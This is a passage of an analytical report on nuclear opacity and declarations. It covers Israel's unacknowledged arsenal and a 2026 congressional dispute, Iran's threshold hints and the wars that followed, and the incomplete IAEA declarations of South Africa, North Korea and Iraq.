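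Every US president since Bill Clinton has also reportedly signed a letter saying that arms control efforts would not target Israel, according to Beyond Nuclear International (2024), an anti-nuclear group. Such a letter would explain how an unwritten understanding between two leaders in 1969 has bound nearly all their successors. But it would be a promise about policy, and it's not obvious that it would also forbid officials to state a fact.

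In practice, the rules seem to depend on who is speaking and how. Gates named Israel as a nuclear power under oath, and the Senate confirmed him the next day. When Castro, a Democrat from Texas, asked about Israel's capabilities at a hearing on 25 March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said he could not answer.

### The dispute of 2026

DiNanno's refusal came four weeks after the United States and Israel jointly went to war with Iran. On 4 May Castro and 29 other House Democrats sent Secretary of State Marco Rubio 11 questions. They asked about Israel's warheads and launchers and whether Dimona produces plutonium. On the war, they asked whether Israel had told Washington about any red lines for nuclear use, whether it had given assurances that it would not use the weapons, and whether anyone had planned for what Israel might do if Iran struck Dimona again.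 The last three questions were about what exactly stopped DiNanno from answering, what guidance the department gives its staff, and who issued it.

In *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, Rostampour (2026) describes the letter as a rare challenge by members of Congress to the American position. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), granting the request would have meant abandoning decades of policy to confirm an open secret. The State Department replied on 1 June by referring the lawmakers to the Israeli government. In *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*, Castro called this response bizarre because the lawmakers had asked for their own government's assessment.

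Two days later, at a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Castro asked Rubio whether Israel has nuclear weapons. Rubio said that Israel had never acknowledged a nuclear programme and that people could have suspicions based on open sources. He added that, to be frank, he thought "most of the world assesses that they do". He said American officials did not say so, however, because Israel had not said so publicly, and he called this practice "a feature of our foreign policy". Rev's transcript of the hearing is mistakenly titled *Rubio Testifies Before Senate Foreign Relations Committee*.

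Rubio was candid by the standards of the subject. He openly described the silence as a policy, which the State Department's letter had not done. But he kept to that policy, attributing the belief to most of the world without saying whether the US government shared it. When Castro said he was shocked that the government would not try to find out Israel's red lines, Rubio called that "a fair observation" and offered a fuller answer in a classified setting, which Castro accepted.

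People outside government discuss the arsenal freely. On 10 November 2026, Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Israel has about 90 warheads, the same number as in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*. They also described substantial building work at Dimona but cautioned against drawing firm conclusions about its purpose from commercial satellite images. The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) reported the same research.

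The figure of 90 warheads is a rough estimate. The federation's researchers base it largely on calculations of how much weapon-grade plutonium Israel has and on its stock of aircraft and missiles that could carry warheads (*Nuclear Notebook*, 2022). Outside estimates put the plutonium at nearly a tonne, enough for about 200 warheads at 4 or 5 kg each, so the lower figure assumes that Israel has not turned all of it into weapons. In *Israeli nuclear forces*, an earlier edition of the estimate, Kristensen and Korda assumed that Israel stores its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, and noted that some analysts put the total as high as 300. Outsiders are therefore confident that Israel has nuclear weapons but could be wrong about the number by a factor of three.

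### Whether the silence still does any good

Defenders of opacity say it has deterred Israel's enemies without setting off an arms race. Their best example is Egypt, which by the 1970s had reason to believe that Israel had the bomb, yet ratified the NPT in 1981 and has not built a bomb of its own. But Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 despite its weapons, and Iraq, Libya and Syria all later pursued nuclear programmes. Defenders can plausibly answer that the attackers in 1973 had limited aims, mainly to recover land that Israel had occupied, and that an announced arsenal might have provoked more programmes sooner, though nobody can test this.

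The argument about protecting the NPT was strong in 1969. The treaty had not yet entered into force, and *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) describes its ratification as uncertain. West Germany and Japan had not yet joined, and an Israeli test would have given them another reason to hesitate. The argument is much weaker now. The treaty has survived open tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, and it would probably survive an American official acknowledging an arsenal that its members already assume exists.

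Opacity may also have restrained Israel itself. A government that does not admit to having nuclear weapons cannot easily threaten anyone with them. According to an Israeli political aide whom Cohen interviewed decades later, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration during the 1973 war, and Meir refused. This account rests on one man's memory of a meeting, and Meir might have refused under any policy. But her refusal fits a pattern, since Israel has fought several wars without making an open nuclear threat.

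Critics' strongest objection is that the policy weakens democratic oversight. In *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), Cohen argued that opacity prevents Israeli citizens from debating the most consequential weapons their government controls. The usual reply is that elected representatives can supervise the programme in private, much as Rubio offered to brief Castro. On the American side, at least, there is little reason to trust this, because a rule meant to prevent public statements also kept information from people who were entitled to it. In 1968 the secretary of state did not know what the CIA had concluded. In 1969 the officials responsible for the policy could not get a record of what the president had agreed, and in 1975 the State Department withheld its own assessment from Congress.

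The lawmakers also complained of a double standard, because the United States openly discusses the arsenals of every other nuclear-armed country. Joseph Cirincione, an arms control expert, makes a similar case in *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons*. Israel's supporters sometimes reply that it never joined the NPT and so has broken no promise under it, but India and Pakistan never joined either, and American officials acknowledge their weapons. A better reply is that acknowledgement might make the double standard more offensive, because Washington would be admitting that Israel had the bomb and continuing to do nothing about it. The lawmakers seem to have anticipated part of this problem, since they offered to pass legislation, as Congress did for India, if an admission had consequences under non-proliferation law.

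The danger of miscalculation in a crisis is the most urgent of these complaints, but ending opacity would only partly address it. Declared nuclear powers also keep their red lines vague, so Iran and the United States would not learn from an Israeli announcement when Israel might use a weapon. Congress could get better answers about the war's risks in private, without any public acknowledgment. The evidence from 1968 to 1975 makes a very strong case for briefing Congress properly, while the arguments for and against a public statement are more evenly balanced.

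Some Israelis want to end the ambiguity for different reasons. In June, the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, proposed prompt but incremental steps towards "selective nuclear disclosure", so that Israel could use its weapons more explicitly to deter Iran and allied armed groups. That would probably make the deterrent clearer, but it would also give up much of what has made the arsenal tolerable to Israel's neighbours, who have not had to respond to open nuclear threats.

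As evidence that countries in the region respond to what they believe about one another's capabilities, the lawmakers quoted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, who said in 2023 that if Iran developed a nuclear weapon, "we will have to get one". The example fits their argument poorly, because Saudi Arabia has lived near an Israeli arsenal for more than fifty years without saying the same about Israel. Saudi leaders may fear Iran more, in which case opacity explains little of the difference. An unannounced arsenal may also be easier to tolerate, and if so, an American official who confirmed Israel's would be taking a risk to tell people what they already know.

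## Iran's hints of nearness to the bomb

Iran, unlike Israel, belongs to the NPT, and it has always denied wanting a nuclear weapon. Yet by 2024 its officials were telling television interviewers how close it could come to having one. Until June 2025 outsiders knew the size of Iran's uranium stock almost to the kilogram, and argued mainly about what its leaders intended to do with it.

### Declarations that followed discovery

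In August 2002 an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed two undeclared sites in Iran, an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran had a legal defence for not declaring Natanz. Under the rules it then followed, a state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, and none had arrived. But Iran had also tested centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran, which the rules clearly required it to report.

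On 21 October 2003, facing possible referral to the UN Security Council, Iran gave the IAEA a declaration that it said covered the full scope of its nuclear activities. It admitted the centrifuge tests, a laser enrichment programme and laboratory experiments in separating plutonium. It left out its designs for a more advanced centrifuge, which inspectors learned about within months, and said nothing about weapons research. The IAEA tests whether declarations are correct and complete. Much of this one was correct, but it was badly incomplete. That December Iran signed the Additional Protocol, which it applied voluntarily until February 2006 and never brought into force.

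The next disclosure came in September 2009, when Iran wrote to the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed the plant publicly. Iran had probably realised that they already knew about it. Iran again relied on the 180-day rule. In 2003 it had accepted a stricter rule, which requires notice as soon as a government decides to build, but in 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old one. The IAEA replied that Iran could not make that change alone.

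In December 2015, five months after Iran agreed to limit its programme in a deal with six powers, the IAEA reported that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some work had continued later, but the agency found no credible sign of any after 2009. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. The findings contradicted years of Iranian denials, but the IAEA's board closed its inquiry, which helped the deal take effect.

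Israeli agents reopened the matter in January 2018 by stealing a large archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The papers described a pre-2004 plan for five warheads. Iran called them forgeries, and Israel had an obvious motive for the timing of their publication, because President Trump was deciding whether to leave the nuclear deal. He left eight days after Prime Minister Netanyahu presented them. But inspectors who followed up leads of this kind found traces of processed uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over such sites amounted to non-compliance, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

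Iran declared its new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the same day and presented it as a response to the board's decision. Iran used this 2025 declaration as a threat, whereas its disclosures in 2003 and 2009 had covered things that others had already found or were about to reveal.

### The stock and the estimates

After the United States left the deal, Iran exceeded the agreed limits in stages. It began enriching uranium to 20 and then 60 per cent in 2021. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that Iran was probably trying to push the United States back into the agreement by demonstrating what it could do. The steps had to be visible for this to work, so inspectors were able to observe much of Iran's enrichment.

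The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has ever accumulated such material. About 42 kg of it makes one significant quantity, so Iran had about ten and a half significant quantities. Another 184 kg enriched to 20 per cent would have added roughly one more. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that Iran could make up to ten bombs if it chose to, but that this did not mean it had one, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

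Published estimates of Iran's breakout time were very short and depended on a few assumptions. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for its first bomb in a week or less, using part of its 60 per cent enriched stock and only four groups of advanced centrifuges. It assumed 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium per bomb, slightly less than a significant quantity. It estimated that Iran could produce enough for almost ten weapons in a month and 16 in five months if it used all its enriched uranium and centrifuges.

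An operator can also make a bomb's worth of uranium faster by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. A plant that can do 5,000 separative work units a year needs about nine days if it starts with uranium enriched to 60 per cent and the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. If the waste contains 20 per cent, the plant needs about five days and only 7 kg more starting material.

General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could make the fissile material for a bomb in under two weeks but would need several more months to build the weapon. But a crude device can use uranium enriched to 60 per cent, so a desperate government might have skipped the last stage of enrichment.

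### Able, unwilling and open to persuasion

Iran usually cited a religious ruling, or fatwa, by Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei as evidence that it did not want a bomb. Officials said the fatwa forbade developing or using nuclear weapons. Critics doubt that it went that far. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran’s ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, calls it a narrow ban on using weapons of mass destruction that Iran falsely presented as a ban on the bomb.

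The fatwa was a statement about intention, which left officials free to talk about capability. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, traces how they did so during the regional war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023:

- In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that nuclear weapons had no place in Iran's doctrine, but that "it is not about the lack of capability". He thought Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.
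- In February his predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, made his comparison with car parts, adding that each part served its own purpose.
- In April, days after Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, the general responsible for guarding its nuclear sites said that an Israeli attack on them, or even the threat of one, might lead Iran to reconsider its nuclear doctrine.
- In May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, but that if its existence were threatened there would be "no choice but to change our military doctrine".

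All of these statements are compatible with the fatwa as it stood. Eslami and Salehi said Iran could build a bomb but did not want to. The general and Kharrazi went further by making that disclaimer conditional. Brewer says this was the first time Iranian officials had threatened to build nuclear weapons if an enemy crossed certain lines.

Outsiders could not be sure whether these statements were government policy. Iranian news agencies repeated the general's warning, which suggests that the authorities at least found it useful, but Brewer thinks some of the talk was uncoordinated and reflected a real debate. The stated conditions were also inconsistent. One former official spoke of any attack on Iranian soil, while others spoke of a threat to the state's survival. This vagueness spared Iran from having to act when Israel struck its territory in April and October 2024. It also let Israel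 learn, with little harm to itself, that crossing most of the stated lines did not lead Iran to build a bomb.

The hints became rarer as Iran's position worsened. In October 2024, while Iran waited for Israel to retaliate for a second missile attack, 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for a change of doctrine, but Eslami played down the prospect of leaving the NPT by listing the steps it would take. In private, Iran was moving closer to being able to build a weapon. Since about March, American and Israeli intelligence had noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgy that could help with one. By July, the American agencies had dropped from their reports a sentence saying Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, though they still did not think it had decided to build one.

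### Two wars and the loss of inspection

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the tunnels at Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA judges that the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material. American bombs could not reach the deepest tunnels. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived.

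The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and formally ended it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to look inside, but Iran refused.

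On 28 February, two days after indirect American-Iranian talks that Grossi had attended, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei and other leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that a ceasefire began on 8 April and that the two presidents signed a memorandum in June. In it, Iran reaffirmed that it would never develop nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Fighting resumed by the end of June.

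The IAEA's reports of June and November 2026 show how little it now knows:

| Subject | What the IAEA knows | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power station | It inspected in June and September 2026 | |
| 60% uranium | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | How much there is now, or where |
| Declared enrichment plants | Attacks hit Natanz and Fordow | Whether Iran has stopped enriching |
| New Isfahan plant | Iran says it came under attack | Where it is, or whether it holds uranium |
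| Centrifuges | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | How many Iran has, or is making |
| Undeclared activity | Unanswered questions about past sites | Whether Iran has undeclared material |

Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow, but not while the American president is threatening its nuclear facilities. It also complains that Washington has offered up to $20 million for information about its programme. Iran has some reason to worry that accurate reports would help an enemy choose targets. But the IAEA normally checks material of this kind every month, and it has told Iran that it cannot rule out diversion without reports and access. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

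Iran's statements about its intentions have also become less steady. In September its top security official said that Iran still avoided building weapons but might leave the NPT (Press TV, *Iran’s nuclear doctrine not changed, but NPT withdrawal possible*, 2026). Two months later the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving and called a revision of defence doctrine inevitable (Press TV, *Iran’s Assembly of Experts*, 2026). These statements come from state media and may be partly for bargaining, since talks are reportedly under way (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

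### The case that nearness invited attack

Israel and the United States could see how close Iran was, because the IAEA reported the figures every three months. They also acted on nuclear grounds in June 2025. Netanyahu said the aim was to set back the nuclear programme, Israel killed scientists it accused of weapons work, and American bombers struck only nuclear sites.

It is less clear that the visible part of the programme drove Israel's decision. Brewer names the expanded weapons research, which Iran was trying to hide, as a key factor. Late in 2024 or early in 2025, Iranian scientists reportedly began exploring a quick route to a crude device. The two kinds of evidence probably reinforced each other, because modest laboratory work is much more alarming in a country with enough uranium for ten bombs than in one with none.

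The claim that a less advanced Iran would have escaped attack is hard to test, but the timing gives some reason to doubt it. In October 2023 Iran was already within weeks of having enough material for a bomb, and for some months this seems to have helped it. The United States held back from censuring Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly for fear that Iran would respond by expanding its programme. Washington also had other reasons to want calm in the region, so Iran's nuclear position doesn't fully explain this restraint.

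Between then and June 2025 Iran lost much of its ability to hit back. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon, and destroyed about two thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. In October 2024 it also destroyed Iran's best air defences and equipment for making missile fuel. Iran's enemies had a reason to attack because it was close to a bomb, and its weakness made attacking much less risky. The hints probably mattered less than either factor. They peaked more than a year before the strikes, and Iran's stock would have worried Israel nearly as much if Iran had said nothing.

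Iran's nearness to a bomb explains the second war less well. By February 2026 its known enrichment plants were in ruins and its officials said that enrichment had stopped, yet the attack was broader than the first. The surviving uranium may have become more frightening once nobody could check it. That is plausible, but it means the danger came more from uncertainty than from visible progress.

### The case that Iran stopped too soon

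Kelly (2025) argues in *Israel’s Air Campaign against Iran Is Exactly Why N Korea Built Nukes* that Iran would probably not have been struck if it had already crossed the nuclear threshold, and contrasts Iran with North Korea, which Trump has refused to attack. On this view, Iran accepted the drawbacks of a weapons programme without getting the protection of a weapon.

A finished weapon would not have protected Iran from every attack. Iran exchanged missile strikes with nuclear-armed Pakistan in January 2024 and fired on Israel twice that year. A bomb might have prevented a campaign to kill the country's leaders, because a government facing destruction has the least reason to hold back. But one or two untested devices would have been a weak deterrent. Israel and its partners intercepted most of the missiles that Iran launched in April 2024, and Israel could have retaliated with far more weapons.

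The larger difficulty is that Iran might not have been able to finish a bomb before someone stopped it. Enriching the uranium might have taken a week, but building the weapon would have taken months, and Israeli intelligence had penetrated Iran deeply enough to plant a bomb in the Hamas leader's bedroom in Tehran. North Korea had advantages that Iran lacked, including artillery within range of Seoul and a border with China. According to 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026), the political scientists Nicholas Miller and Vipin Narang suggest that North Korea is an outlier, which would make it a poor guide to what Iran could have done.

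Stopping short of a bomb also worked for a long time. Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003 partly because it feared attack, and more than twenty years passed before one came. Narang and Vaddi say in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* that Iran's hedging was often successful before the 2025 war ended it. A secure arsenal would probably have been safer than staying at the threshold, but trying to build one might have brought the war sooner.

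Iran's leaders may still decide that waiting to build a bomb was a mistake, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) warned. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* predicts that they will try again, using many small, hidden workshops instead of large plants under mountains. Such a programme would give outsiders much less to count.

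### The regional explanation

Both explanations assume that the nuclear programme caused the wars, but Iran's regional policy may have caused them instead. Groups Iran supported attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and February 2024. Israel struck Iranian territory twice in 2024, both times in response to Iranian missile attacks, and the second strike spared the enrichment plants. Hamas's attack had also changed how much risk Israel would accept. *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*, from the Middle East Institute, NUS, argues that the attack destroyed Israel's confidence that it could deny its enemies the means to surprise it.

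This accounts well for 2024 and for Israel's readiness to go to war the following year. It does not explain why the United States, which had tried to restrain Israel in 2024, bombed Iran in June 2025 and hit only three nuclear sites. Decades of regional hostility had also not led either country to attack Iran's enrichment plants openly before then.

For the 2026 war, the two causes are much harder to separate. The targets included Revolutionary Guard command centres, missile sites and military airfields, which suggests a wider aim than stopping a bomb. But in the talks before the attack, the United States demanded that Iran give up its enriched uranium, and Iran's security chief still insists it will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

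## How truthful formal nuclear declarations have been

Iran's 2003 declaration was largely correct but left out a great deal, and several other governments have also filed incomplete declarations. South Africa, North Korea, Iraq, Libya and South Korea are the best-documented cases, because outsiders eventually learned much of what each had omitted. These governments tended to declare what they expected inspectors to find and omit the rest.

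When a state joins the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, its initial report to the IAEA need not explain the past purpose of its nuclear material. This gave South Africa a way to hide a small arsenal without writing anything false.

### South Africa's silence

South Africa began enriching uranium at a pilot plant near Pretoria in the 1970s, while it was outside the NPT. In 1978 its government approved a three-phase plan for using a bomb to get foreign help. In the first phase, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had one. In the second, if Soviet-backed Cuban forces in Angola threatened South African territory, it would consider telling the United States and other powers privately. If that brought no help, in the third phase it would consider a public announcement or an underground test. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the plan never got past its first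 phase. By the end of the programme South Africa had six finished devices, one of them usable only for a test, and an incomplete seventh, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020).

F. W. de Klerk decided to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme soon after becoming president in September 1989. Pauly (2025), in *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, quotes a diplomat's summary of a meeting that November, where officials discussed what to tell inspectors. They thought that even three years of cleaning would probably leave traces of weapon-grade uranium in the pilot plant, and that the IAEA's equipment would detect them. South Africa would therefore admit to having made the uranium. But it could melt down the bomb cores and destroy some records, and the manufacture of weapons "need never be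 admitted". De Klerk accepted this plan.

South Africa dismantled its bombs between July 1990 and June 1991. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its initial report on 30 October, declaring several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium but not mentioning weapons. Stumpf later recalled of the inspectors, "They never asked us, so we never had to lie." Nic von Wielligh, a South African nuclear official, wrote that the report lay on the table "like the corpse with a dagger in its back" at the first meeting with inspectors, and that nobody asked about weapons.

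Whether this counts as a false declaration is debatable. The NPT binds a state only from the day it joins, and IAEA officials agreed that South Africa did not have to explain the uranium's past. The list of material was apparently correct and complete. But the government had planned the report to mislead, and had destroyed papers that would have exposed the plan.

South African officials feared being treated like Iraq, where inspectors were then destroying nuclear equipment. De Klerk finally told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. Kelley thinks the government, which expected elections and the end of apartheid, wanted to leave a clear record. A new government would presumably have discovered the secret anyway.

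### Checking a past nobody had watched

The IAEA had to establish that South Africa had declared all its uranium, although inspectors had never seen the pilot plant running. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the total in the product, the waste and any losses, but the operators had never measured the waste precisely because it was worth so little. The waste filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did. If the cylinders held a tonne of uranium-235, for example, a 3 per cent measurement error would amount to 30 kg, which could hide the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

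Inspectors dealt with this by comparing the plant's old operating records with its declared output. In September 1992 they were still reporting "apparent discrepancies" at both of South Africa's enrichment plants, according to the Belfer Center. After 21 months, the IAEA accepted in September 1993 that the inventory was complete. Staff then spent years opening and measuring drums of mixed waste, and the agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

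After the 1993 admission, the IAEA also had to confirm that the bombs were gone. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos recount that it had to add nuclear weapons specialists to its team. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only IAEA employee with clearance to examine the designs. The team also compared records of the uranium sent to the state arms manufacturer with records of what came back, and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

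Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, says that everything South Africa declared about its weapons "proved to be true as far as could be determined". The two sides had agreed that inspectors would not ask about foreign suppliers or delivery systems, which limited what could be determined. Kelley reports that in 1993 one of the former weapons plants was making magnets suitable for enrichment centrifuges, and that this work may have helped A. Q. Khan's smuggling network.

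South Africa faced almost no penalty for having hidden the bombs. The United States had lifted its main sanctions the day South Africa joined the NPT, after the country met conditions about apartheid, and did not reimpose them when it admitted to the bombs. South Africa regained its seat on the IAEA's board in 1995 and kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, under inspection. Stumpf still complained that outside pressure during the verification had been excessive and could have derailed it.

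The IAEA would now struggle to repeat the exercise from its own files, because it refused to share the detailed findings with member states and then lost most of them. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them in 2009.

### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not submit its initial report until 4 May 1992. It declared separating about 100 grams of plutonium (other accounts say 90) in one operation in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. That is about an eightieth of a significant quantity. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, explains how the IAEA's laboratories found within months that this declaration must have been incomplete.

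Inspectors had taken smears from inside the sealed cabinets where workers handled the plutonium. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium-241, but nearly 5 per cent of its plutonium-241 turns into americium each year. The amount of americium in a smear therefore shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The smears pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991 rather than a single operation.

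The waste and the declared plutonium also contained different shares of plutonium-240, though the shares should have been the same if both had come from the same fuel rods. IAEA veterans interviewed by PNNL, an American national laboratory, remembered the agency's head, Hans Blix, comparing the two to a pair of gloves that didn't fit. North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had become mixed with the new. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's explanations could account for part of the evidence, but not for the smears.

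The samples proved that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, but the IAEA said it could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright estimated that the country might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, and warned that such estimates could be too high because nobody wanted to underestimate the amount.

The best remaining evidence was probably underground. American satellite photographs showed two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had disguised shortly before inspections began. At one, workers had buried the lower floor of a two-storey building. Inspectors visited it in September 1992, before they had seen the photographs, and found what looked like a one-storey military building. When they asked to examine the space below, North Korea refused.

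On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection, which it had hardly ever done before. North Korea announced 15 days later that it was leaving the NPT, but suspended its withdrawal just before it took effect. In 1994 North Korea destroyed another source of evidence by emptying the reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer tell where in the core each fuel rod had been. They needed the positions to work out whether North Korea had replaced the original fuel.

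The United States began seeking UN sanctions, but former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and negotiated a freeze. Under an agreement that October, North Korea would receive two reactors that were harder to use for weapons, and could delay for years answering questions about its past nuclear activities. Its false declaration had caused a crisis that came close to war, and North Korea had gained leverage in the negotiations by refusing to correct it.

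The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the NPT the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Its 2008 declaration to the countries negotiating with it again left out enrichment, and in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a large enrichment plant.

North Korea now proclaims the nuclear capability it once concealed, but other governments refuse to accept its status as a nuclear-weapon state. In September 2026, one of its diplomats told the UN that this status could never be reversed (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026). In November, its foreign minister rejected a new G7 call for disarmament (Kim, *North Korea’s top diplomat denounces G7 for demanding denuclearization*, 2026). Later that month, its leader, Kim Jong Un, called for more weapons, days after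 ignoring President Trump's offer to meet (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, 2026).

China's position on North Korea's nuclear status is less clear, though nobody in this dispute doubts that the weapons exist. CNA's *South Korea says China has not accepted North Korea* (2026) describes concern that China might be tacitly accepting that status, because public accounts of a summit between Kim and President Xi Jinping did not mention denuclearisation. *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (Yi, 2026) reports that a South Korean official insisted on 3 December that China still did not recognise North Korea as a nuclear power.

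### Iraq's disclosures

Iraq had been an NPT member for two decades when the 1991 Gulf War exposed its secret effort to build a bomb. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and would lift crippling sanctions only if Iraq complied. The IAEA handled the nuclear work and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

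Saddam Hussein's government responded by secretly destroying most of what it had not declared, along with many of the records. It expected a short inspection that would find nothing. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, told the scientist preparing the nuclear disclosure to write only about "activities that are known already". Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which uses Iraqi records captured in 2003, shows that officials kept closely to this rule. They admitted to plans for a centrifuge factory and to a weapons research centre when inspectors produced evidence of each. They stripped a centrifuge laboratory to its frame and removed the surrounding topsoil because they thought they could keep it secret.

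The UN required Iraq to submit "full, final and complete" disclosures, and Iraq repeatedly had to replace them. In July 1995 it admitted to a biological weapons programme but denied having put the agents into weapons. Kamel fled to Jordan on 7 August and began talking to inspectors. Within a week an Iraqi official had listed the programmes Kamel knew about and noted which ones Iraq had declared. Iraq then admitted to the undeclared ones, including biological warheads and a failed crash programme in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb. To save face, officials locked boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, hinted that inspectors should look there, and blamed him for hiding them.

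The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq's disclosures had been a genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, however, the new information surprised the UN and convinced Western analysts that Iraq was very good at hiding things. Kamel had also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but his account of the deception made a much stronger impression.

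### Why confessing looked as dangerous as lying

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why Iraq found it so hard to escape sanctions. They would continue while Iraq denied having had programmes that inspectors suspected. But admitting to one would prove that earlier declarations were false, making others less likely to believe the next declaration or agree to lift the sanctions. An admission reduces the amount still hidden, but it also shows that the government can hide things successfully. If listeners give more weight to that ability, they trust the government less as its declarations become more accurate.

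Confessing to something inspectors have discovered does a government much less harm, because they already know it lied. A government facing this dilemma is therefore likely to make its admissions after inspectors find evidence, as Iraq did.

Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam had trouble controlling his own officials. Even those with permission to disclose something feared that he would punish them for it, so they did not reliably carry out his decisions to be open. Pauly thinks this blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. Iraqi leaders also doubted, with good reason, that anything they did would get the United States to lift sanctions. In March 1997 the US secretary of state said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and in 1998 he stopped cooperating.

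The two explanations are fairly compatible. Disorder inside the government made Iraq's declarations worse than its leaders intended, and American policy gave those leaders little reason to improve them. Pauly finds no new evidence for another common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons, though it would help explain why he tolerated some doubt. In private, Saddam complained that he had "not even one screw" left to give up.

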